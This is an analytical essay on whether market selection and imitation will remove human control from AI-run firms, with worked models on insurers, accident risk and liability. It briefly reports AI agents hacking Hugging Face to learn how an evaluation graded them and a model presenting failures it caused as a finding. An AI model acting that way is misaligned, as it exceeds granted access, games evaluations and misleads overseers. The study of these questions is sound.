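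Neither response supplies the missing measurements. Pavitt reviewed the work that followed the 1982 book and judged that progress had been greatest where researchers added empirical evidence and least where the discussion stayed theoretical. Nobody has measured how likely an insurer is to copy a rival's automated approval in a given year. The model is therefore better for suggesting the order of events, in which human approval ends before the firm does, than for estimating when they will happen.

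AI may also weaken Nelson and Winter's explanation of why a satisfied firm leaves its routines alone, which assumes that search is costly and managers have limited attention. Nelson and Winter accepted that firms plan some of their behavior by careful calculation, and AI could greatly increase how much firms plan this way. If an AI system can compare thousands of ways to handle claims every night, an insurer earning 18% may learn about the 21% option without setting out to find it. The truce could still stop the insurer from acting, but the insurer would no longer be keeping human approval out of ignorance.

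### How an industry gets locked in

An industry can miss the best routine even when search is cheap. In some versions of Nelson and Winter's model, innovation is cumulative, so new techniques tend to be close to the one a firm already uses. Suppose that human review and automation both start with a productivity of 1.00, and one insurer improves automation to 1.05. Three successive improvements of 3% would raise human review to 1.09. But the first would raise it only to 1.03, so an insurer that already has 1.05 rejects it and never gets to the second. Once the other insurers have copied the early leader, they all look for techniques close to automation, and their claims handlers' skills fade. Early luck could equally lock an industry into human review.

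*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, shows how a similar lock-in could arise when every firm in an industry delegates its strategy to AI. The paper uses a mathematical model with proofs and a worked example, not a computer simulation. Each firm's AI has a catalog of possible business models, which may contain trillions of entries, and a set of theories about the results each would produce. Every period, the AI updates its beliefs, forecasts the results of each option over a fixed number of periods, and picks the option with the highest expected value. The firm carries out the choice, and the AI learns from the result but never finds out what the other options would have produced.

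The main theorem is that, with probability one, the industry settles into a self-confirming equilibrium after some finite time. Each AI then predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and makes the best choices given its beliefs, but its beliefs about options it hasn't tried can remain badly wrong. New business models become rare long before the AIs have exhausted their catalogs. The theorem assumes that each AI starts with at least one correct theory of what it will observe, so the lock-in doesn't come from poor reasoning or too little computing power.

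The worked example uses the same market as the earlier one about firms that hurt their rivals, with a price of 100 minus total output and a cost of 10 per unit. Each AI can choose an output of 22.5, 30 or 45. Given its starting beliefs, it expects profits of about 837, 778 and 534, so both AIs choose 22.5. The price is about 55 and each firm earns about 1,013, which is more than its AI expected, so both AIs keep choosing 22.5. A firm that switched to 30 while the other stayed at 22.5 would earn 1,125, but its AI never learns this because it never tries 30. The mistake raises both firms' profits at their customers' expense.

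The same could happen to human approval. If the AIs start out believing that it loses money, they will not try it, so they will not find out if they are wrong. They may keep it for just as long if they start out with it in place and it does reasonably well.

A manager can break the deadlock by adding a business model that is missing from the catalog, but the *Strategy Science* paper shows that she may not want to. In slightly changed notation, she goes ahead only if

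η β^d (2ω − 1) S > C + φ + η(1 − β^d) V

Here η is the chance that she finds something useful, S is the present value of the savings she expects from it, and C is the cost of looking. The market takes d years to settle down again, and β is her yearly discount factor. ω is her estimate of the probability that the market returns to its comfortable state rather than to fierce competition. φ is the losses she expects from retaliation and disruption, and V is the value of leaving everything alone.

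If η = 0.5, β = 0.9, d = 2, ω = 0.75, S = $30 million, and C and φ total $1 million, the left side is about $6.1 million. If the firm is currently worth $40 million, the right side is $4.8 million and she goes ahead. If it is worth $100 million, the right side is $10.5 million and she leaves the AI alone, although the idea is just as good. Nelson and Winter's satisfied firm also makes no change, but this manager reaches that decision by careful calculation.

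The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that the firm earns nothing during the years the market takes to settle, which is why a more valuable firm has more to lose. An insurer that tried human approval on a tenth of its claims would give up very little, and V would hardly matter. The paper also assumes that only people can notice that the catalog is incomplete. The research it cites for this is mostly from 2024 or earlier, and the paper leaves open whether the human advantage will last. The lock-in among options already in the catalog doesn't depend on that advantage.

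The model also has a fixed set of firms, none of which grows, closes or faces a new entrant, so it contains no market selection. The paper suggests that settled industries may increasingly be challenged by new entrants, whose business models the incumbents' AIs have never dealt with. Such an entrant might offer human review to customers who have had none for years, or automate an industry that still uses human review.

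## The case that AI-run firms will displace firms that keep humans in charge

AI may come to make better and faster business decisions than people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this for investment, supply chains and resource allocation. A company that kept strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. The researchers add that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

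They also give reasons why the disadvantage could grow. A claims handler takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing. Investors may therefore prefer firms that depend little on people. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety and minimum-wage rules for their staff, but have few equivalent costs for AI. And if people expect AI to take over claims handling, fewer will learn it and fewer insurers will pay to train them, so good handlers could become scarce before AI can do their whole job.

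In the replicator equation, easy copying and eager investors raise selection strength, λ, while labor costs and a shortage of handlers raise the control cost, g. A small control cost today would not refute the argument, because supervised firms could still lose market share quickly if that cost kept rising. In an invented example with λ = 1, supervised firms would take 220 years to fall from half the market to a tenth if the control cost stayed at 1% of the price, but 20 years if it started at 1% and rose by one percentage point a year.

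Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition favors AI-run firms, but they largely assume the strength of that pressure. Their discussion of competition doesn't estimate the cost of human control or the strength of selection, or say when "eventually" would be. The word "displaced" is also ambiguous, because human control could disappear from a firm without any market selection. A manager who insists on human review could lose her job to one who doesn't, even if the firm never loses a customer.

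The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the case is stronger than Kulveit and colleagues make it. He thinks they should have stated the further assumption that owners will increasingly set up AI systems to act on their own, because that is more efficient, and that owners who don't will lose to those who do. He also doubts that rules requiring human oversight would help. A firm could employ many overseers and still have no human control, because overseers who can't follow what the AI is doing, and who expect to lose their jobs if they slow it down, have little reason to object.

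Mowshowitz reports an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that humanity's loss of influence could take five to ten years. Todd's estimate isn't about market shares, but for selection among firms to cut supervised firms from half the market to a tenth in the same time, λg would have to be between 0.22 and 0.44. At the λ of 0.8 estimated earlier for an average US insurer, the control cost would have to be 27% to 55% of the price, far more than human review is likely to cost. At Lemonade's λ of about 5, a control cost of 4% to 9% would be enough. So a decline this fast is conceivable where firms need little capital to grow, but among ordinary insurers it would have to come mostly from imitation.

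### Natural selection and domestication

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made an earlier version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He imagines companies that at first check their AI's work carefully, then drop the checks to save money after months or years without a correction. Later they give the AI vague goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist, he writes, "will simply be outcompeted". But these companies drop their checks after a long run of good results, and much of the human control could be gone before any firm closes.

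The formal part of the paper is about AI systems, not firms. Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many of them, base new ones on old ones, and copy the successful ones. Hendrycks concludes that selection will tend to favor "selfish" AIs, meaning those whose behavior helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it.

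He also argues that anyone who expects selection to be weak must show that AIs adapt slowly, that there are few kinds of them, and that they compete little. A skeptic about firms needs to show less than that. In the replicator equation, supervised firms lose market share at the rate λgx(1 − x), which is small if any one of its factors is small. For example, selection would be weak if growth followed profit only loosely, even among many different firms that adapted quickly.

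Hendrycks compares a business that still uses human labor to a clothing company that insists on manual looms. The comparison fits a firm that refuses to use AI, but the supervised insurer uses the same AI as its rival and adds a human decision at the end. It is more like a mill with power looms that pays someone to inspect the cloth. Whether or not the inspector is worth her wage, she adds much less to the mill's costs than weaving by hand would.

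Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also evolved through variation, inheritance and selection, and most are friendly because breeders wanted friendly dogs. So far, people act as breeders of AI by deciding which systems to develop and release. Competition need not change what they select for. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because regulators demanded safety and passengers preferred it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

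Hendrycks anticipated this reply, arguing that people who choose AIs under competition mostly choose what keeps them competitive, so calling them breeders changes little. Boudry and Friederich have a good case on selfish AIs, because a company has no obvious reason to want an AI that works against it. But their reply gives much less reason to expect human control to survive. Even if an AI is perfectly obedient, an insurer that lets it make the final decision may have lower costs than one that pays handlers to check it. The airline example is more relevant, since it concerns a costly practice that survived competition. But everyone can see a plane crash, whereas a customer who receives a payout may not know whether a person approved it.

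Both sides, including Boudry and Friederich, expect dangerous results if AIs copy themselves and compete without human supervision. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, Boudry says that reading Hendrycks made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich became less worried about them. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a paper in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. An AI-run company that could open further companies and choose the AIs to run them, without asking anyone, would be a step from the breeder scenario toward the ecosystem one.

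### Why companies barely evolve

Companies do not reproduce in this way at present. The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the Price equation, the same identity that Holm and colleagues applied to firms, to explain why that matters. His simple version states that the change in an average characteristic equals the covariance between that characteristic and relative fitness. He also mentions a correction term for characteristics that change between generations. With that term, the equation for firms is:

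Δz̄ = Cov(w_i, z_i) + E(w_i Δz_i)

Here z_i is a characteristic of firm i, such as the proportion of its claims that a person decides, and z̄ is the industry average, weighted by market share. Relative fitness, w_i, is the firm's new market share divided by its old one. The covariance measures selection and is negative if firms with more human control lose market share. The last term, also an average weighted by the old market shares, measures change inside the firms.

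For the shrinking supervised insurer in the earlier example, w is 0.8 and Δz is −0.25, while its rival's w is 1.2. The equation gives the same two losses of ten points:

Selection: 0.5 × (0.8 − 1) × (1 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (1.2 − 1) × (0 − 0.5) = −0.10

Change inside firms: 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.10

If every insurer had the same amount of human control, the covariance would be zero, however fiercely they competed.

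Yudkowsky argued that selection adds up over time only if offspring resemble their parents. DNA is copied so accurately that a gene with a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations and then serve as the basis for another gene. A company's spin-off may have little in common with its parent, because much of a company's character depends on its leaders, who can't be copied. If the resemblance is gone after four generations, only four generations of selection can accumulate. Yudkowsky concluded that people design the complex features of companies, and that bankruptcy adds little information about which designs work.

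This argument is convincing for complex features, but dropping an approval step is simple. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a single round of selection can have dramatic results if the winning variant already exists. His example was a self-copying machine that loses the circuit meant to stop it. Lemonade and Allianz's German pet insurance business already settle many claims automatically. Selection can favor such a practice even if the firms that use it have no offspring, as long as they keep the practice and grow.

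Firms don't have offspring, which limits how fast a good one can expand. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern asks why, if companies differ so much and so persistently in efficiency, the excellent ones don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. He answers that companies vary and face selection but can't replicate. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful, and a company bought by a better one tends to keep its old character. Part of the difficulty is the tacit knowledge that Nelson and Winter described, which a firm can't write down for a new branch.

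### Firms that can copy themselves

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks AI-run firms could overcome this limit. If all the workers and managers are AIs, a firm can copy its best engineer, including the engineer's skills and judgment, or a whole team that works well together. Copies of the chief executive could review every product and answer every customer. Each copy could pass what it learned to all the others. A successful firm could then start another much like itself, which human firms can't do in Gwern's account.

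Patel is only 25% confident that this roughly describes such firms, and he is writing about AIs that can do basically anything a person can. Still, the idea suggests how automated firms could win without having lower costs. An AI-run insurer can copy its claims department overnight, while a supervised insurer has to find and train more handlers each time it grows. Suppose both insurers earn 5% on sales at a steady price, but the automated one can turn profit into growth twice as fast, with a λ of 2 instead of 1. It grows at 10% a year and the supervised insurer at 5%. In 44 years the supervised insurer falls from half the market to a tenth, as it did with a 5% control cost, even though its costs are no higher than its rival's.

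How much copying helps depends on what limits growth. The supply of skilled people often limits a law firm or a software company, so copying them could raise λ a great deal. An insurer also needs capital to back its policies, and capital can't be copied. Patel adds that the AIs running a company would know everything about it, while its shareholders would know roughly nothing. Investors might therefore hesitate to finance rapid expansion.

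Patel expects data and intellectual property to become the main protection against rivals, so the firms he describes would not all be equally good even if they could all obtain equally skilled AI workers. General Motors might hire or copy engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data behind it. An insurer's record of past claims could protect it in the same way.

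Even if every insurer rents the same AI, selection can still act on the control cost, because insurers can differ in whether a person approves the AI's decisions. Critics of the selection argument often reply that sharing the same AI would leave insurers too similar for selection to have much effect. Boudry and Friederich make a related point when they write that natural selection "loses traction" as companies borrow innovations from one another. Sharing the same AI does make imitation easier, because an insurer can then copy a rival just by changing who has the final say.

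Whether selection or imitation then has the larger effect depends on λ and on how many firms have already automated. The table is based on the assumptions that control costs 5% of the price and that a tenth of the supervised business switches to automatic decisions each year.

| Supervised share of the market | Lost to imitation per year | Lost to selection per year, λ = 1 | Lost to selection per year, λ = 5 |
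|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 points | 0.45 points | 2.25 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 1.25 points | 6.25 points |

Selection is slow at first because automated firms are still small. If imitation starts at 10% a year, which is a guess, it will have removed much of the human control before selection speeds up. If firms search for new routines only when profits disappoint, as in Nelson and Winter's growth model, the threat of selection prompts them to change, but imitation removes most of the human control.

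### Human teams against AI teams

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind model an economy in which any firm can rent unlimited copies of one AI at a fixed price. They distinguish competence, which raises output per worker at any size of firm, from coordination, which determines how well output holds up as the firm grows. They emphasize that their results are scenarios, not forecasts.

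Their opening example has 14 people. Six coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and six writers have the reverse. Two coordinators have a skill of only 1 in each, but they help others work together. Coordination is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. A team's competence, L, depends on its average coding skill, a, and its average writing skill, b:

L = 2/(1/a + 1/b)

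The formula penalizes a team for its weaker skill. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI with a skill of 3 in both would therefore beat each of these people individually but lose to a mixed team that coordinates equally well. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of combining different people "mosaic intelligence". Copies of a single AI all have the same weaknesses, so combining them doesn't provide this advantage.

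Output per worker in a firm of m workers, with average coordination c, is:

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last is the output lost to coordinating more people. Output per worker is highest when m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, which gives six people for coders and writers. Two such teams produce 165 units in total. Adding a coordinator to each raises the total to 182, even though the coordinators are the least competent people in the economy.

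When an AI arrives that only matches the average person in competence and coordination, all 14 people keep their jobs. But AI firms increase supply and lower prices, so pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators.

Whether a better AI displaces people gradually or suddenly depends on how it improves. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which people won't work for less than 1, the same as the rent for one AI copy. In the gradual case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI cuts its coders and writers little by little, from 4.58 (the model allows fractions) to none when the AI's skills reach about 3.30, and survives as an AI-only firm.

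In the sudden case, the AI's skills stay at 4 and its coordination improves. The figures below follow from the formula.

| AI's coordination | Best number of copies | Output per AI copy | Output per person in a human team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.75 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| 0.86 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

People and AI copies cost the same, so whichever produces more per head is cheaper per unit of output. Human-only firms are competitive until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. Just above that level, they all disappear, and the number of coders and writers at work drops from twelve to zero.

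For an economy with one kind of human worker, the general result depends on whether teams that mix people and AI do better than the average of human-only and AI-only teams. If they do, firms reduce their share of people gradually. If they do worse, firms use only people or only AI, and a small improvement in the AI can switch the whole industry from human-only to AI-only firms.

"Sudden" here describes change with respect to the AI's abilities, not time. The model compares states in which every active firm breaks even and no newcomer could make a profit. It leaves out the years of losses and shrinking that might come between these states, as if λ were infinite. It also tracks only how much each type of firm produces, not what happens to individual firms. Even the sudden case could therefore consist entirely of imitation, with human-only firms dismissing their staff and carrying on with AI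 instead of closing.

The supervised insurer already combines people and AI, and the formula gives an idea of what a person costs such a firm. Suppose an AI-only team of 11 copies, with skills of 4 and coordination of 0.85, replaces one copy with a human coordinator who also costs 1. The team coordinates a little better, but her low skills reduce its competence, and its cost per unit rises by about 4%. In the model's final state, that is enough to eliminate her job. In a real market with weak selection, that could take decades. She would cost the firm nothing extra if she accepted pay of 0.53 or caught errors that the model leaves out.

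The most extreme scenario requires AI coordination above 1, meaning that output per copy keeps rising as a firm grows. In a very large market, almost all production then moves to a single AI firm, though human firms can survive in small markets. Imas and colleagues name regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI providers as likely obstacles. Current AI teams are also far below that threshold. Research they cite finds that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team adds about 40% to 60% to its output. They note that this probably understates the benefit of larger AI teams, because it ignores how much sooner they finish.

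## The case that survival favors firms that keep human control

If the human coordinator in the model by Imas and colleagues caught enough costly mistakes to pay for herself, competition would favor the firm that employs her. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Even if human control costs a firm money in most years, it might help the firm survive by preventing a rare, ruinous accident.

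### What kind of control pays for itself

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that having a person approve every decision, as the supervised insurer does, will either become a formality or lose out to something less safe. They have more faith in audits, in monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and in automatic stops. For example, an insurer could let its AI pay routine claims, send the doubtful ones to a handler, and halt all payouts if the daily total doubles.

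If handlers saw only one claim in twenty, control would cost less, but no person would decide the other nineteen. If the cost fell in proportion, it would drop from 5% of the price to 0.25%. With λ = 1, selection would then need about 880 years to cut supervised firms from half the market to a tenth.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety is good for business comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is a small sample, and a regulator took away Cruise's license, so market competition alone did not cause its setback. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that races to the bottom on safety were common in industries such as meatpacking, steamboats and mining, because companies could push the costs of accidents onto others. They contrast transport,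 where people can easily trace a crash to a product, with social media, where harm is hard to trace. Insurance claims probably lie in between, because a customer knows that the insurer refused her claim but may not know that the refusal was a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that controlling AI doesn't seem especially hard, even without first making it pursue the right goals. They concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. Narayanan repeats this caveat in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) calls some attempts to automate all human labor "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds.

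One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. If that is right, a firm that pays for human control gets less protection for its money. *AI is not a normal technology*, by the pseudonymous writer theahura (2026), sees no reason why AI couldn't also manage other AIs, since developers can record people doing a job and train on the recordings. This objection is more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons for firms to want well-controlled AI, but a firm has no business reason to employ a person to control it if another AI does so equally well and costs less.

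### What human checking still adds

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do the work of Epoch's staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

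In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the standard for each. In an earlier test, AI had failed all of their colleague Anson Ho's own tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

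A single improvement in the AI can make human review cost more than it saves. Suppose reviewing a claim costs $5, an error costs $200, and the handler catches every error. Review pays for itself as long as the AI gets more than 2.5% of claims wrong. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2%, review goes from saving $3 per claim to losing $1, even though the handler still catches every error. Epoch's results may also overstate what a claims handler adds, because the models did best on clearly defined tasks, and many claims are more routine than research.

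### Why maximizing profit can end in failure

Even if human control costs more than it saves on average, the most profitable firms may not be the ones that last. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modeled an entrepreneur who starts a firm with capital y. The firm's earnings vary randomly, with mean m and variance s per year. She decides how much cash to take out for herself and her investors, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. Profit is the expected value of all these withdrawals, discounted at the interest rate r:

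V = E ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dW(t)

Here W(t) is the total withdrawn by time t, and T is the time of failure. Dutta and Radner count withdrawals because an entrepreneur who maximized earnings would never pay her investors anything.

Each dollar left in the firm makes failure less likely, but this protection is worth less as the firm gets richer. At some level of capital, b*, keeping another dollar adds exactly one dollar to V. An entrepreneur who maximizes profit pays out everything above that level, so the firm's capital never exceeds b*, and a long enough run of losses can always wipe it out. The firm faces this danger again and again, so it is certain to fail eventually, and the expected time until it does is finite.

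An entrepreneur who withdraws a constant amount w each year, less than the firm earns on average, lets its capital grow without limit. The chance that the firm never fails is then

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

Suppose a firm starts with $100 million and earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. The interest rate is 5%, and cash kept in the firm earns nothing. Then b* is about $84 million.

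| Withdrawals | Chance of never failing | Value of withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above $84 million | 0% | $216 million |
| $8 million a year | 63% | $142 million |
| $5 million a year | 92% | $96 million |

Investors would get the most from the first policy, but they could still fund the $8 million policy if they require only $1.30 of value per dollar invested. An entrepreneur has to maximize profit only when investors demand the most her firm could return. Dutta and Radner conclude that if new firms are varied enough, almost none of the survivors after a long time will have maximized profit, even if new firms keep arriving. As in Blume and Easley's model, an owner who leaves more money in the firm can outlast one who earns a higher return.

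The theorem is about eventual survival, but the profit-maximizing firm in the table lasts about 120 years on average, long enough for its industry to change a great deal.

Dutta and Radner's entrepreneur can also choose how much risk to take. She picks the activities with the best ratio of average earnings to variance when the firm is nearly out of money, and switches to those with the highest average earnings, even if they are riskier, when capital is near b*. An insurer run this way might drop human approval in good times and want it back in a crisis, after its experienced handlers have left.

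### Fast growth with rare accidents

A simpler example shows how accidents can reverse the advantage of a fast-growing firm. A firm without human control grows 10% in a normal year but loses 80% of its capital in a year with an accident. A controlled firm grows 5% every year. If the chance of an accident is p, the uncontrolled firm's average growth is 10% − 90p percentage points. Its long-run growth rate, G, takes account of the fact that gains and losses multiply:

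ln(1 + G) = (1 − p) ln 1.10 + p ln 0.20

| Yearly accident risk | Uncontrolled firm's average growth | Uncontrolled firm's long-run growth | Controlled firm's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 8.1% | 5% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 8% | 2.8% | −4.0% | 5% |

After an 80% loss, a firm has to grow fivefold to recover, which takes about 17 years at 10% a year. At a 5% annual risk, accidents come every 20 years on average, so the firm spends most of its time recovering. The uncontrolled firm wins on both measures if the annual risk is below about 2.7%, or one accident in 37 years, and loses on both if it is above about 5.6%.

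Mistakes in ordinary claims are unlikely to cause an 80% loss at the home insurers in the earlier examples, because a loss of that size would exceed a full year's premiums for an average US property and casualty insurer. The example better suits a firm whose AI can trade large sums or damage many customers' systems before anyone notices.

### How careless firms can survive

Market selection depends on the total size of each group of firms as well as on the long-run growth of a single firm. Suppose many uncontrolled firms start with half an industry's capital, controlled firms have the other half, and accidents strike firms independently, with a 5% risk each year. After 50 years, about 72% of the uncontrolled firms are smaller than a controlled firm that started at the same size. Yet uncontrolled firms together hold about 56% of the capital, because the 8% that never had an accident have grown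 117-fold. If accidents instead hit all the uncontrolled firms in the same years, perhaps because they all rent the same AI, they typically hold about 25% of the capital after 50 years. A shared weakness would therefore make selection for human control much stronger, but only after an industry-wide disaster.

Selection may also act too late. At a 5% yearly risk of an accident, 60% of uncontrolled firms get through their first decade without one, and by then they are 59% larger than controlled firms that started at the same size. Their rivals may copy them long before the accidents happen. A decade without an accident is weak evidence of how large the risk is, since 82% of firms with a 2% yearly risk would also avoid an accident for that long.

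New capital can rescue a firm after an accident. At a 5% risk, the uncontrolled firm grows as fast in the long run as the controlled firm if new money restores it to about 43% of its earlier size after each accident. Dutta and Radner suggest that firms in their model go bankrupt because raising new money is costly, so their result would also be weaker if investors readily refinanced failing firms.

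Outsiders may also bear much of the damage. If they bear half of it in the example, the uncontrolled firm loses only 40% of its capital in an accident, and its long-run growth at a 5% risk rises to 6.7%. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a real case. Hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company with no say in how OpenAI controlled them, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

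Liability law can make a firm pay for such harm, but limited liability caps what its owners can lose. Suppose an accident does damage worth three times the firm's capital, again at a 5% risk. If the owners had to pay for all the damage, they would lose 5.5% a year on average. With limited liability they gain 4.5%, because each accident costs them only what they put in. The firm still closes, but investors have a reason to open another like it, so the practice can continue after the firms that use it fail. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that, worse, a company could be so large that its failure would take much of civilization down with it.

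### Insurance as a selection pressure

Liability insurance can replace the rare loss from an accident with a yearly premium, which would make selection act sooner. In the example with a 5% risk, an accident costs the uncontrolled firm 90% of its starting capital compared with a normal year, so the expected loss is 4.5% of capital a year. If an insurer covered the whole loss for that price, the uncontrolled firm would grow at a steady 5.5% and beat the controlled firm. But insurers also charge for their expenses and profit. If claims took up 58% of premiums, as they did in US property and casualty insurance in 2025, the premium would be about 7.8% of capital and the uncontrolled firm would grow by only 2.2%.

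This works only if the insurer can tell the two firms apart. If it charged both the same premium based on their average risk, each would pay about 3.9% of its capital. The uncontrolled firm would then grow by 6.1% and the controlled firm by 1.1%, unless the controlled firm went without insurance.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion that applies to any use of AI gives a firm no discount for keeping people in charge. But it leaves each firm to pay for its own accidents, which in the example cuts the uncontrolled firm's long-run growth to 1%, though the effect may not show until its first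 accident.

Others have begun to sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the system before offering cover, so its prices can reflect how well the AI works. A firm would then have a reason to keep human reviewers if they reduced its losses by more than they cost, but it would also have a reason to replace them with an AI checker that reduced losses as much for less money.

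## Market power and managerial slack as protection

A firm can keep reviewers who prevent too few losses to cover their own pay if its prices are high enough to cover the shortfall. How large a shortfall it can cover depends on its market power, which is its ability to charge more than its costs without losing most of its customers. Economists usually measure market power by the markup, the price relative to the cost of producing one more unit.

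Suppose a supervised insurer charges 100 for a policy. Human control costs it 8, and everything else, including claims, costs 80. It earns 12 instead of the 20 it could earn without human control, and it can continue indefinitely. If automated rivals push the price down to 85, they still earn 5, while the supervised insurer loses 3.

| Price | Profit with human control | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|
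| 100 | 12 | 20 |
| 90 | 2 | 10 |
| 88 | 0 | 8 |
| 85 | −3 | 5 |

The supervised insurer eventually closes at a price below 88 unless someone covers its losses. At higher prices, it can lose market share but won't run out of money.

Human control costs the owners 8 in every row, so market power makes it easier to afford but does not reduce its cost. The insurer also needs slack, meaning its managers can spend more than the minimum without anyone stopping them. They must then spend the extra money on reviewers rather than on higher salaries or a nicer building.

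### The quiet life and X-inefficiency

In 1935, the British economist John Hicks gave a reason to expect slack in firms with market power. He observed that a monopolist's profit often changes little near its maximum, so finding the exact maximum may not be worth the trouble, and concluded that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life" (quoted in Alchian and Kessel 1962, *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*).

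Suppose the insurer is a monopolist without human control. It sells 1,000 policies at 100, and each increase of 1 in the price loses it 50 customers. Its best price is 100, which earns 20,000. A manager who carelessly charges 98 sells 1,100 policies and earns 19,800, only 1% less. Adding human control costs 8 per policy and cuts profit to 12,800, even if the insurer raises its price to 104, its new best price. Hicks's argument explains why a monopolist might be careless about small sums, but a manager who gives up 36% of the profit needs a stronger motive than avoiding trouble.

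The American economist Harvey Leibenstein thought firms put up with large losses too. His *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966) introduced X-inefficiency, the gap between a firm's actual costs and the lowest it could achieve. Most of the studies he reviewed estimated the harm from monopoly prices and tariffs at well under 1% of national income. Yet when the International Labour Organization sent advisers to factories in Asia and Israel, unit costs often fell by more than 25%, mainly through better layouts and work methods and without new capital. In Egypt, one oil refinery had for years produced nearly twice as much per worker as another less than half a mile away. The less productive refinery began to catch up under new managers, with the same workforce.

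Some firms went back to their old methods after the advisers left, so ignorance can't have been the whole problem. Leibenstein argued that employment contracts leave much of people's effort unspecified, and that when competition is light, people accept lower output in return for less pressure and better relations with colleagues. This arrangement resembles the truces that Nelson and Winter described. Leibenstein called his evidence "spotty" and acknowledged that nobody had shown these firms to be typical.

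He also described how an industry could settle at unnecessarily high costs. In his model, each firm tries harder when the industry's average cost falls. For example, suppose each insurer's cost is 44 plus half of last year's industry average. Costs then settle at 88, even if 80 is possible. If an automated insurer with a cost of 80 takes a fifth of the market, the others' costs settle at about 86.7, or about 85.3 if it takes half. These numbers are invented, but they show how competition can reduce costs at older firms without closing any of them.

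Those savings need not come from human control. If 5 of the supervised insurer's 80 in other costs is waste, it can cut the waste when the price falls to 85 and earn 2 while keeping its reviewers. A badly run firm may therefore be able to cut more than a well-run one before it has to reduce human control.

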